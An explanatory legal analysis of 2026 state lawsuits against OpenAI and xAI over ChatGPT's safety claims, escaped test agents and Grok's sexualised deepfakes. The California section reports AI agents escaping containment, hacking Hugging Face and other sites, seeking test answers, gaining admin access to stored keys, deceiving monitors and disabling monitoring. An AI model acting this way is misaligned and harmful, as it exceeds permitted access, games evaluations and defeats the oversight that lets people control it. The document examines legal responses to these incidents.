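OpenAI says it trains its models to be safe, and it responded to the October suits by listing its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The company had released ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter rules on subjects such as suicide and sex, in August. Fortune reported that all the incidents in the October suits might date from before that release. If so, OpenAI could argue that the court no longer needs to order changes, though the company could still owe penalties for earlier conduct. Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

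*Free speech.* OpenAI could argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as it protects books. It has raised the First Amendment in a private lawsuit over the Florida State shooting. A victim's widow replied that OpenAI can't use free speech to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's suit against Character Technologies, which had made a similar argument. The judge said she wasn't yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that ruling.

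The First Amendment defence wouldn't help OpenAI much against the deception claims, since the amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. It is more relevant to remedies, because Florida has requested an order that ChatGPT stop using the word "I", which would directly control the wording of its answers.

In three private suits over the same shooting, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The judge in the Character Technologies case treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. If other judges follow her, Florida's claim about age verification would survive more easily than its claim about what ChatGPT told particular users.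 The consumer protection counts don't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, because Florida's statute covers services as well as goods.

A company isn't liable for puffery, which means boasts so general that no reasonable person would take them as facts. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is probably puffery, and so is Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The slogan about keeping teenagers safe by default is more specific, since it implies that particular protections are in place and work.

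The most specific statement is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly advanced AI. Florida alleges that the team got 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest hardware. A court could check that figure. But breaking the pledge doesn't prove that it was deceptive when OpenAI made it, and OpenAI would argue that it didn't influence anyone's decision to use ChatGPT. Consumers do care about general safety claims, but those are harder to prove false.

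The June 2026 ruling against Meta should help the states because it left a jury to decide whether the company's denials of addiction were false. A judge could likewise let a jury decide whether OpenAI's use of the word "safe" was false.

OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, although it gives less protection to a company whose own system writes the answers.

### The fight over which court decides

OpenAI first tried to move Florida's case to federal court, where companies often expect more favourable treatment. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, according to Breckenridge's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had tried to prevent the move by stating in its complaint that it made no federal claims.

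In September the federal court sent Florida's case back to state court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) gives two reasons. A state claim doesn't become a federal case just because it relies on a breach of federal law, and COPPA doesn't trigger "complete preemption", a rare rule that turns certain state claims into federal ones. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA displaces Florida's claim about children's data. A federal appeals court in California rejected that argument in *Jones v. Google* (2023), where the state claims had the same requirements as COPPA.

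The ruling helps the other eight states, though federal judges elsewhere don't have to follow it. If OpenAI could move all nine cases to federal court, it could ask for a single judge to handle them before trial. State courts have no similar way to combine cases across state lines. OpenAI therefore faces nine judges who may disagree, with appeals going to nine state supreme courts. Defending the cases separately will cost more, and one bad result could set the price for settling the rest.

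### Florida's request for an immediate order

On September 28, soon after getting its case back, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case ends. The state wants the judge to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, and forbid the company from developing new AI models without independent safeguards. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state also wants ChatGPT to stop prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

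Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had endorsed slowing AI development, citing the company's public statements in favour of it. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his office wrote. But OpenAI said in October that it wanted policies that applied to every AI company, which is different from agreeing to stop alone while competitors continue.

Florida has to show that it is likely to win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, that money couldn't repair it, and that an order would serve the public. The request about minors follows fairly naturally from the complaint, but the request about new models is much harder to justify. In June Florida asked the court to stop deceptive practices and the unlawful collection of children's data, and it didn't specifically ask for limits on model development. Its new evidence consists partly of incidents involving AI agents, including attempts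 to hack US government websites, whereas most of the complaint is about conversations with a chatbot. A county judge may also hesitate to control research in California because of harm to consumers in Florida.

No ruling on the injunction had been reported by early December 2026. The eight October cases were still at an early stage, and OpenAI had not settled with any of the nine states or lost to any of them at trial.

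### Products on sale and models still in testing

Consumer protection law fits the complaints about ChatGPT because OpenAI advertises and sells it to the public. If a state proves its case, a court could order better age checks, bar OpenAI from making specific safety claims and impose a penalty large enough to matter to the company. The states could also obtain a settlement like Meta's, with an outside auditor and protections that are on by default.

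A deception ruling has a limited effect on safety, though, because OpenAI could comply by making fewer promises and leaving the chatbot unchanged. To require a safer design, a state would normally need to win an unfairness claim, which requires proving that the harm outweighs the benefits.

Consumer protection laws are much harder to apply to models that OpenAI hasn't released. Arizona's and Iowa's statutes both cover conduct connected with the sale or advertisement of merchandise, and a company that runs a private experiment isn't selling anything. When test agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, and no consumer had bought the agents. Observers quoted by MLex (2026) disagreed about whether such laws could help curb unsafe testing of products that aren't yet commercial.

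A state could try to connect the test to a sale in two ways. If OpenAI tells customers that it tests its models responsibly, and its tests have escaped its control, that assurance may be deceptive. This argument would let a court punish the assurance but might not let it restrict the tests. A state could also argue that careless testing is part of producing the models that OpenAI later sells. That argument would cover the tests themselves, but a judge would have to accept that an unfair practice can occur before any consumer is involved. Iowa's separate count gives a court the chance to decide how far a state can police a developer's experiments.

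## California's suit over OpenAI's escaped test agents

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped from the company's internal tests and broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI had not sold these agents to anyone, and one of the models running them was a research prototype that it never planned to release. While the nine suits over ChatGPT mainly concern a product that people use, California is asking a court to control how OpenAI develops and tests models before there is any product. By early December, no court was known to have ruled on California's claims.

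### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack into computer systems. It had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and left off safeguards used in its public products, but it ran the test in what it called "a highly isolated environment". The agents still reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. It identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

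Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and July 13, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The company estimated the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

The known damage was small for an attack of that size. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

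Hugging Face knew by then that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Both accounts may be partly right. Drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's staff, after an internal investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. They found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and only then realised that OpenAI was behind the attack. So OpenAI had noticed a problem itself, but its monitoring had not shown whom its agents were attacking.

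OpenAI shut down the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It also asked the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what happened.

### The first letters and subpoenas

On August 3, a coalition of 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to OpenAI asking for records and a halt to certain tests. The coalition said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, warned of the consequences when companies release powerful AI systems "without sufficient safeguards", though OpenAI had not released the prototype.

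Alabama went further with a subpoena, which, unlike the letter, OpenAI had to answer or challenge. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and dates from August 19 or later. Its 16 requests cover almost everything about the July test, including all materials on the unreleased model and the names of everyone involved. Alabama also asked OpenAI to identify every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model testing, and to hand over the related documents. Those complaints could be the most valuable evidence in the case, because a warning from inside the company before July would make it hard for OpenAI to call the escape a surprise. Employees might hesitate to put concerns in writing, though, if they expect a state to collect their names.

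OpenAI could object that an unreleased prototype falls outside the "trade or commerce" that Alabama's law covers. But courts usually don't decide such arguments until after an investigation, and Alabama can reasonably ask whether OpenAI misled its existing customers.

Bonta's investigation became public in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. On September 25, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, and the pause ended the next day, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Delaware served a subpoena on November 2, two weeks before California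 sued.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties as defendants. California plaintiffs often include unnamed defendants so they can add people or companies later. Unlike Florida, California did not name Sam Altman. The Foundation's safety committee makes it a natural defendant, but Bonta also supervises the Foundation as a charity, so he is seeking penalties from an organization whose assets his office is supposed to protect.

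Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and created a public nuisance, which section 3494 of the Civil Code allows a public official to abate. OpenAI told users and the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Bonta alleges that it removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and continued despite evidence that its precautions were too weak. He blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

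Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the popular description of the AI as "rogue". This matters legally because OpenAI ran the agents itself and told them to attempt difficult hacking tasks, so it can't blame others the way the opioid distributors blamed doctors and drug dealers.

The state also describes other incidents. The details below come from the complaint, EconoTimes and Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

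| Where the agents went | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| RubyGems, a library of shared software | Agents uploaded thousands of packages in May and June 2026; the site suspended new registrations for several days in May |
| DseWiki, a German reference site | Agents made about 17,000 edits in the same two months |
| Australian government websites | Agents took data |
| OpenAI's own systems | Agents gained administrator access, including to the system that stores passwords and keys |
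| Dozens of other organisations | OpenAI warned them that agents had entered their systems; some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses |

The incidents in May and June are especially important because they came before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew about them, it had a warning that its agents could get out. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" such signs. Evidence that OpenAI chose to ignore them would support the allegation that it "knowingly" endangered the public, but if it missed them, it may only have been careless.

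OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company will find its own figure hard to dispute, but without a public list of the incidents, outsiders can't tell how many involved a break-in and how many were harmless. On July 28 OpenAI had reported finding only "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. That was a narrower category, so the later figure doesn't prove the earlier statement false.

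Bonta accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing his investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so. Only 47 days passed between the September 30 subpoena and the lawsuit, and a large company can take longer than that to collect and review its records. The short timeline may not persuade a judge, however, if OpenAI had a list of incidents ready and withheld it.

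Bonta sued instead of asking a court to enforce the subpoena and waiting for the documents. The suit lets him demand evidence and take testimony from OpenAI's staff under the ordinary rules of litigation, with a judge supervising. But he had to write the complaint without much of the evidence he had asked for, which may be why he relied so heavily on OpenAI's published reports.

### A claim that doesn't depend on a sale

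California's suit is the first state case to concentrate on testing, though Iowa's October suit over ChatGPT already included a separate count about testing autonomous agents. That count qualifies the BBC's view, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), that California's appears to be the first state suit over the incident.

The UCL's wording gives California an advantage because it prohibits "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice" and, unlike the Arizona and Iowa statutes, does not require a sale or an advertisement. In *Cortez v. Purolator Air Filtration Products* (2000), the California Supreme Court applied the UCL to an employer's failure to pay overtime, even though the workers were not its customers. OpenAI tests models as part of a business that makes money from them, so a court could treat the testing as a business practice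 even if the tested model never goes on sale.

California then has to show that the practice was fraudulent, unfair or unlawful. Any one of these is enough.

### Whether OpenAI's assurances were deceptive

Under the UCL, "fraudulent" means likely to deceive the public, so California, like the states suing over ChatGPT, doesn't need to find customers who relied on a statement. It still has to show that the law covers statements like OpenAI's descriptions of its testing.

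The best precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered criticism of its overseas factories by saying, in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities, that workers were treated fairly. A Californian sued, alleging that these statements were false. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected them because they were part of a public debate. The California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It held that a company's factual claims about its own operations are commercial speech when made to promote sales, even outside an advertisement. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the issue.

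A California judge could treat OpenAI's safety reports and blog posts as commercial speech because they described how the company made its product, as Nike's statements had, at least if customers were part of the intended audience. OpenAI could argue that it wrote some of them for researchers and policymakers. It might also hope that the current US Supreme Court would give companies more protection than the California Supreme Court did in Nike's case.

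OpenAI could also dismiss its promise of "robust" monitoring as puffery. A commitment in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on severe risks, is more useful to the state. Bonta alleges that the framework called for continuous monitoring and that OpenAI didn't carry it out, according to Headwaters Wire. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similarly accused companies of deception for breaking their published privacy policies. A policy describes what a company does, so keeping it online while doing something else can mislead people.

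California would need evidence from the time OpenAI made each statement. If OpenAI described its test environment as secure in April and the first agents escaped in May, the April statement might have been reasonable at the time. California would have a much better case if the company repeated the statement in June after learning of the escapes. OpenAI will also point out that it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. Those warnings help its defense if they gave readers a realistic idea of the danger, but a general warning doesn't correct a specific claim that agents couldn't escape.

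OpenAI may argue that the way it ran its experiments didn't influence customers' choice of ChatGPT. That is probably true of most people who use it for recipes or homework. Businesses that give OpenAI confidential information have more reason to care, particularly if test agents reached the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords, because its assurances about testing would then also be assurances about the security of customers' data.

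*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an AP report, quotes the most serious contrast Bonta draws, between OpenAI's promises of safety and its alleged training of models that cheat on tasks and "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Bonta also relies on an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. These disclosures help prove the danger but weaken the claim that OpenAI hid it. Using them as evidence may also lead other companies to publish less.

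### Whether careless testing is unfair or unlawful

A ruling that the tests were unfair or unlawful would better help California change the tests, not just what OpenAI says about them.

California's courts have not settled on one definition of unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, some require a conflict with a policy that the legislature has written into law, and some use the federal test. The balancing test suits Bonta best, because the second test would require him to identify a relevant statute and the federal test would require him to show how the break-ins injured consumers.

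OpenAI has a good argument that such tests are useful. A developer has to find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack before deciding how to protect the public from it, and the refusals OpenAI builds into its products could hide the answer. Bonta can accept this and still object to how OpenAI contained the agents. After the attack, OpenAI said it was imposing stricter controls on its systems "at the cost of research velocity". That suggests better precautions were available in July and that their main drawback was slower research, which is close to what Bonta alleges about the company's priorities.

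There is some precedent for treating poor computer security as an unfair practice. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC bring such a claim against a hotel company after hackers stole its customers' payment details. OpenAI's responsibility is more direct than Wyndham's, because OpenAI ran the agents that did the hacking. But the Wyndham hackers took data from the company's own customers, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the relevant sense. A court using the federal test might also doubt that a company with its own security team is the sort of consumer the law protects.

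For an "unlawful" claim, the state has to show that OpenAI broke another law. California's computer crime statute forbids knowingly entering a computer without permission. OpenAI says it didn't know what the agents were doing, so the state would have to prove that someone at the company did, or persuade a judge that knowing the agents were likely to escape was enough.

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which California passed in 2025, looks more relevant. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of models. It also bans materially misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The first page of Bonta's complaint lists neither the act nor his 2025 agreement with OpenAI among its legal grounds. One possible reason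 for omitting the act is that it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. Another is its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires the potential for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nothing known about the Hugging Face attack came close to that threshold. A worse escape might meet it, and the act could then apply to an unreleased model more directly than the UCL does.

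### Whether a risk can be a public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a public nuisance as one that affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons". OpenAI can argue that a break-in at Hugging Face affects only that company, which can sue for its own losses. The state will have a stronger case over RubyGems and online reference sites, because large numbers of people depend on them. It will probably also ask the judge to treat all 80 or more incidents together as a continuing danger to anyone with a computer on the internet.

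Bonta is most concerned about what might happen next. According to Bot Mutiny, he told reporters that AI agents could hack into the power grid. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The court will have to decide how far such fears can support a nuisance claim.

Judges have long treated some dangers as nuisances before anyone was hurt. Examples in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* include storing explosives in a city and keeping a vicious dog. But the danger had to be real and fairly close. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), owners of offices near an airport sued over jet fuel tanks that they feared would explode. A California appeals court held that fear of a future injury was not enough for a private nuisance claim.

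OpenAI's tests are easier to challenge as a nuisance than those fuel tanks, which had not exploded, because the agents had already escaped repeatedly. California can also cite the lead paint decision, which let governments seek money to remove a hazard before it poisoned more children. A judge could therefore rule cautiously for the state by finding a nuisance in the probability of more break-ins like the ones in 2026. The court would not have to decide how likely an AI system is to disable the power grid one day, which experts dispute.

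The judge must also weigh the seriousness of the danger against the value of OpenAI's work. If the controls OpenAI has added since July have made another escape unlikely, there may be little left to abate. If agents kept escaping after the company announced its improvements, the state's case would be much stronger.

### What a judge could order

Bonta wants an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, disgorgement of OpenAI's gains, and a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation of the UCL. The maximum penalty for each of the two named defendants would be $200,000 if the court counted only 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million Californians who saw a misleading assurance. Disgorgement would be hard to calculate because OpenAI earned nothing from a prototype it never sold. The state would have to identify income from other products that resulted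 from the misleading assurances or from saving money on safety.

The injunction matters more than the money for future models, but it would be the hardest part to write. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data security programme. The order didn't specify what the laboratory had to do, so a judge enforcing it would have had to supervise the laboratory's security in detail. That decision doesn't bind California's judges, but an order to "test models safely" would be too vague in the same way.

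California courts can also decline to hear a UCL claim that would require them to regulate an industry. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to oversee staffing levels in nursing homes, partly because a state agency already did so. No California agency inspects AI tests in the same way, so declining to act would leave OpenAI's testing largely unsupervised. That is a reason to hear the case, although the judge may still lack the technical expertise it requires.

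The most practical orders would name an action that an outsider could verify. These are possibilities, not terms that Bonta is known to have requested:

| Possible order | How a judge could check it |
|---|---|
| Report every loss of control to the state within a fixed period | Compare the reports with OpenAI's own records |
| Run hacking tests only on computers with no route to the internet | Send an outside expert to inspect them |
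| Stop a test if its monitoring fails | Examine the records of the test |
| Give an independent monitor access to internal tests | Read the monitor's reports and question its staff |
| Develop only models that are safe | No agreed method |

An independent monitor would avoid some of the difficulty, since a specialist could review new kinds of tests as they arise and take serious disputes to the judge. OpenAI might agree to one, as Meta agreed to an outside auditor. On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). The wording leaves unclear whether the evaluators would see models that OpenAI doesn't intend to release. If they wouldn't, they would have missed the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

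Abatement could also include money. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, argues that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. That argument would support a fund to help the owners of affected systems find and repair what the agents left behind. A fund to protect every internet-connected computer would be far harder to justify, because most of that spending would be needed to stop human hackers anyway.

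A complete ban on hacking tests would be the simplest order to enforce but possibly the most harmful, because OpenAI would know less about the abilities of the models it releases. If a judge wanted to pause the tests, an order that lasted until an expert approved the containment would carry less risk than an open-ended one.

### OpenAI's reply that every lab has this problem

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the AP that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

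The problem is wider than OpenAI. On August 6, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test run by a contractor, according to SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Anthropic had described incidents of its own. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

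But a practice can be unreasonable even if the whole industry follows it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried a reliable radio at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Pusateri's argument may even help California, since OpenAI should have foreseen a danger that every lab knew about. And if no lab could reliably contain its agents, OpenAI's assurances that it could do so might look worse.

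The argument is more persuasive about remedies. An order that slowed only OpenAI would leave the same danger at its competitors and might give them an advantage. Bonta can answer that he has to start somewhere and that OpenAI has admitted to losing control more than 80 times. He said in September that he was also watching whether the rest of the industry obeyed state law.

On November 12, four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a broader suit in the same San Francisco court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including a false report to Philadelphia's police. One of the nonprofits' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The nonprofits also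 rely on the UCL, but a private plaintiff must show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. Bonta doesn't have to, so his narrower suit has a better chance of reaching a ruling on the tests.

Another nonprofit, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI alone in late September. It argued that the company had "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to control agents it knew were loose, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

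### The first rulings to expect

A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's reply was probably due in mid-December at the earliest. The company could try to move the case to federal court, as it did in Florida, but both of Bonta's claims rest on state law. It is more likely to file a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss.

For that motion, the judge would assume that Bonta's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they amount to a violation. The ruling could settle, at least for this case, whether internal testing counts as a business practice and whether repeated escapes can be a public nuisance. If either claim survives, Bonta can demand the incident records he says OpenAI withheld, including those about models the public has never seen.

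## What an AI company escapes by moving to another state

OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, so California's courts can hear any claim against it, including claims over its escaped test agents. In 2025 its leaders reportedly discussed leaving the state. By then, Elon Musk had moved several companies' charters out of Delaware and several head offices out of California. Such moves can free a company from some state powers, but a state can still apply its consumer protection law to a company that sells to people there.

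### Five ways to leave

A company reincorporates by exchanging one state's charter for another's, which usually takes a shareholder vote and some filings but doesn't require any employee to move. A company can also move its headquarters while most of its staff stay where they are, because courts normally look for what the US Supreme Court called the "nerve center" in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the place where top executives direct the business.

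Moving researchers or data centres is slower and costs far more. A company can also stop offering a product to a state's residents, or leave the United States.

| Move | What it defeats | What it weakens | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reincorporating | The old state's power to revoke the charter | Shareholders' power to enforce directors' duties, if the new state's law is looser | Consumer protection, public nuisance, subpoenas from states with customers |
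| Moving headquarters | The old state's power to hear every kind of claim | Claims over events outside the old state; its charity oversight, if a charity leaves too | Consumer protection for local customers; charter revocation |
| Moving research or data centres | Nothing outright | Claims over testing; court-ordered inspections | Consumer protection, charity oversight, charter revocation |
| Withdrawing a product from a state | Consumer protection claims over future sales there | Public nuisance; the reach of that state's courts and subpoenas | Claims over past sales; charity oversight; charter revocation |
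| Leaving the country | Charter revocation, if the company gives up its American charter | Subpoenas; collection of penalties | Claims over American customers; court orders against property still in the country |

A company that moves also comes under the supervision of its new state. Texas attracts companies that dislike Delaware's courts, but its attorney general won $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024, in a case about facial recognition, and $1.38 billion from Google in 2025. Texas also has an AI law, in force since January 2026, that only its attorney general can enforce.

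### What Musk gained by leaving Delaware

In 2018 Tesla awarded Elon Musk a pay package initially valued at about $56 billion, and a stockholder with nine shares sued. In January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the award because it found that Musk controlled Tesla and had failed to prove that the package was fair to the company (O'Connell, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package*).

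Musk responded by moving his companies' charters to other states. Neuralink, his brain implant company, became a Nevada corporation within days but kept its headquarters in Fremont, California, according to AP News' *Elon Musk's Neuralink moves legal home to Nevada* (2024). SpaceX moved its charter to Texas the same month, and Tesla followed in June after a shareholder vote.

Tesla's move did not end the stockholder lawsuit in Delaware, which concerned decisions the company had made under its Delaware charter. On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package, holding that cancelling it was "an improper remedy", but did not decide whether the package had been fair (Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025)). Cancellation was improper because nobody could return Tesla to its position before the award (Cape Gazette's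 *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Chancery Court's Tesla decision* (2025)). The stockholder received $1 in damages.

Reincorporating in Texas changed what Tesla's shareholders can do in future. Under the internal affairs doctrine, Texas law now governs their relations with Tesla's directors. A 2025 Texas statute lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for anyone suing on its behalf. Within days, Tesla set the minimum at 3%, a stake worth roughly $30 billion. The stockholder whose case overturned Musk's pay held nine shares, too few to bring such a case now.

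The main practical effect of reincorporating in another state falls on investors much more than on attorneys general (AGs), but it could still matter for AI safety. The duty of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance profit against a public benefit is an internal matter that shareholders enforce. If Anthropic reincorporated in a state with a weaker version of that duty, its investors would have less power to enforce it, but every AG could still sue over what Anthropic tells its customers.

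Elon Musk's xAI dropped its public benefit duty without moving to another state. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation (PBC). According to The Decoder, that status required xAI to publish a report each year with an outside assessment of its effect on society and the environment. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports, but the change became widely known only in 2025. Since 2020, Delaware has also let a PBC become an ordinary corporation by a simple majority vote, unless its charter requires a larger one. OpenAI could not change its structure as quietly because a charity controlled it, and two state attorneys general had authority over the charity.

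### How states still reached xAI

In December 2025 xAI added image editing to its chatbot, Grok. Users of X, the social network that xAI then owned, found that Grok would edit photographs to undress people without their consent. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that millions of sexualised images followed, mainly of women and girls.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14, 2026. Two days later he sent xAI a cease and desist letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). He relied on public decency laws and on a statute against deepfake pornography that had taken effect two weeks earlier, according to CalMatters (2026). None of these laws depends on where a company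 is incorporated, but Bonta would have to sue to enforce the letter.

SpaceX, a Texas corporation with its head office in Texas, bought xAI on February 2. Bonta continued the investigation. xAI said it had added measures to refuse requests for sexualised images of real people, but Bonta argued that stopping "doesn't mean you get a pass on what you did" (The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*). By early December there was no public sign that California had sued over the images.

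xAI was based in Palo Alto when the investigation began, so California's case is an imperfect test of what a distant company can avoid. Lawsuits from two other states are a better one. On November 23, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence, the new name for xAI, in coordinated cases described in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Neither state chartered the companies or hosts their headquarters. They sued under their consumer protection statutes, according to Chen (2026), in *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*.

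Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart from its competitors. It also alleges that the company removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. Both states say the companies misled the public about safety. SpaceX responded with a long statement about protecting children. No court had ruled on either suit by early December.

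SpaceX's purchase of xAI complicated the question of who pays. A company that buys another's shares doesn't normally take on its debts, and the worst of the conduct came before the February 2 purchase. xAI can still owe penalties for that period. To collect from SpaceX, the states would need to prove that it took part in later violations, or persuade a court to disregard the separation between the companies. Many courts apply the law of the subsidiary's state of incorporation when deciding whether to disregard that separation, so where a company incorporates can indirectly affect a state's case.

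Naming SpaceX also lets the states ask for an order against the company that now controls Grok. xAI has challenged a California AI statute in federal court, which it would have had little reason to do if a Nevada charter exempted it from California law.

### Which courts can hear a case

When a company is not at home in a state, the state's courts can hear a claim against it only if the claim is connected to what the company does there. The US Supreme Court's 2021 decision about Ford made that connection easier to establish, because a claim can now "relate to" a company's local business even if that business did not cause the injury.

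Online services raise a further problem, because a company may offer the same website everywhere without targeting any one state. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian bought clothes online while in California. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, installed tracking software on his phone and used his data to build a profile of him. Shopify replied that it had treated him like a customer anywhere else. The Ninth Circuit ruled against Shopify by ten votes to one. It held that a company can be sued in California without singling out the state, as long as it knowingly does business with devices there.

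The dissenting judge in Briskin feared that a company could be sued wherever its customers took their phones. A chatbot developer is close to that position, because it sells subscriptions in every state and can usually tell roughly where a user is. State courts don't have to follow Briskin, and attorneys general usually sue in state court, but OpenAI and SpaceX would struggle to argue that they do no deliberate business in a state where they have paying customers.

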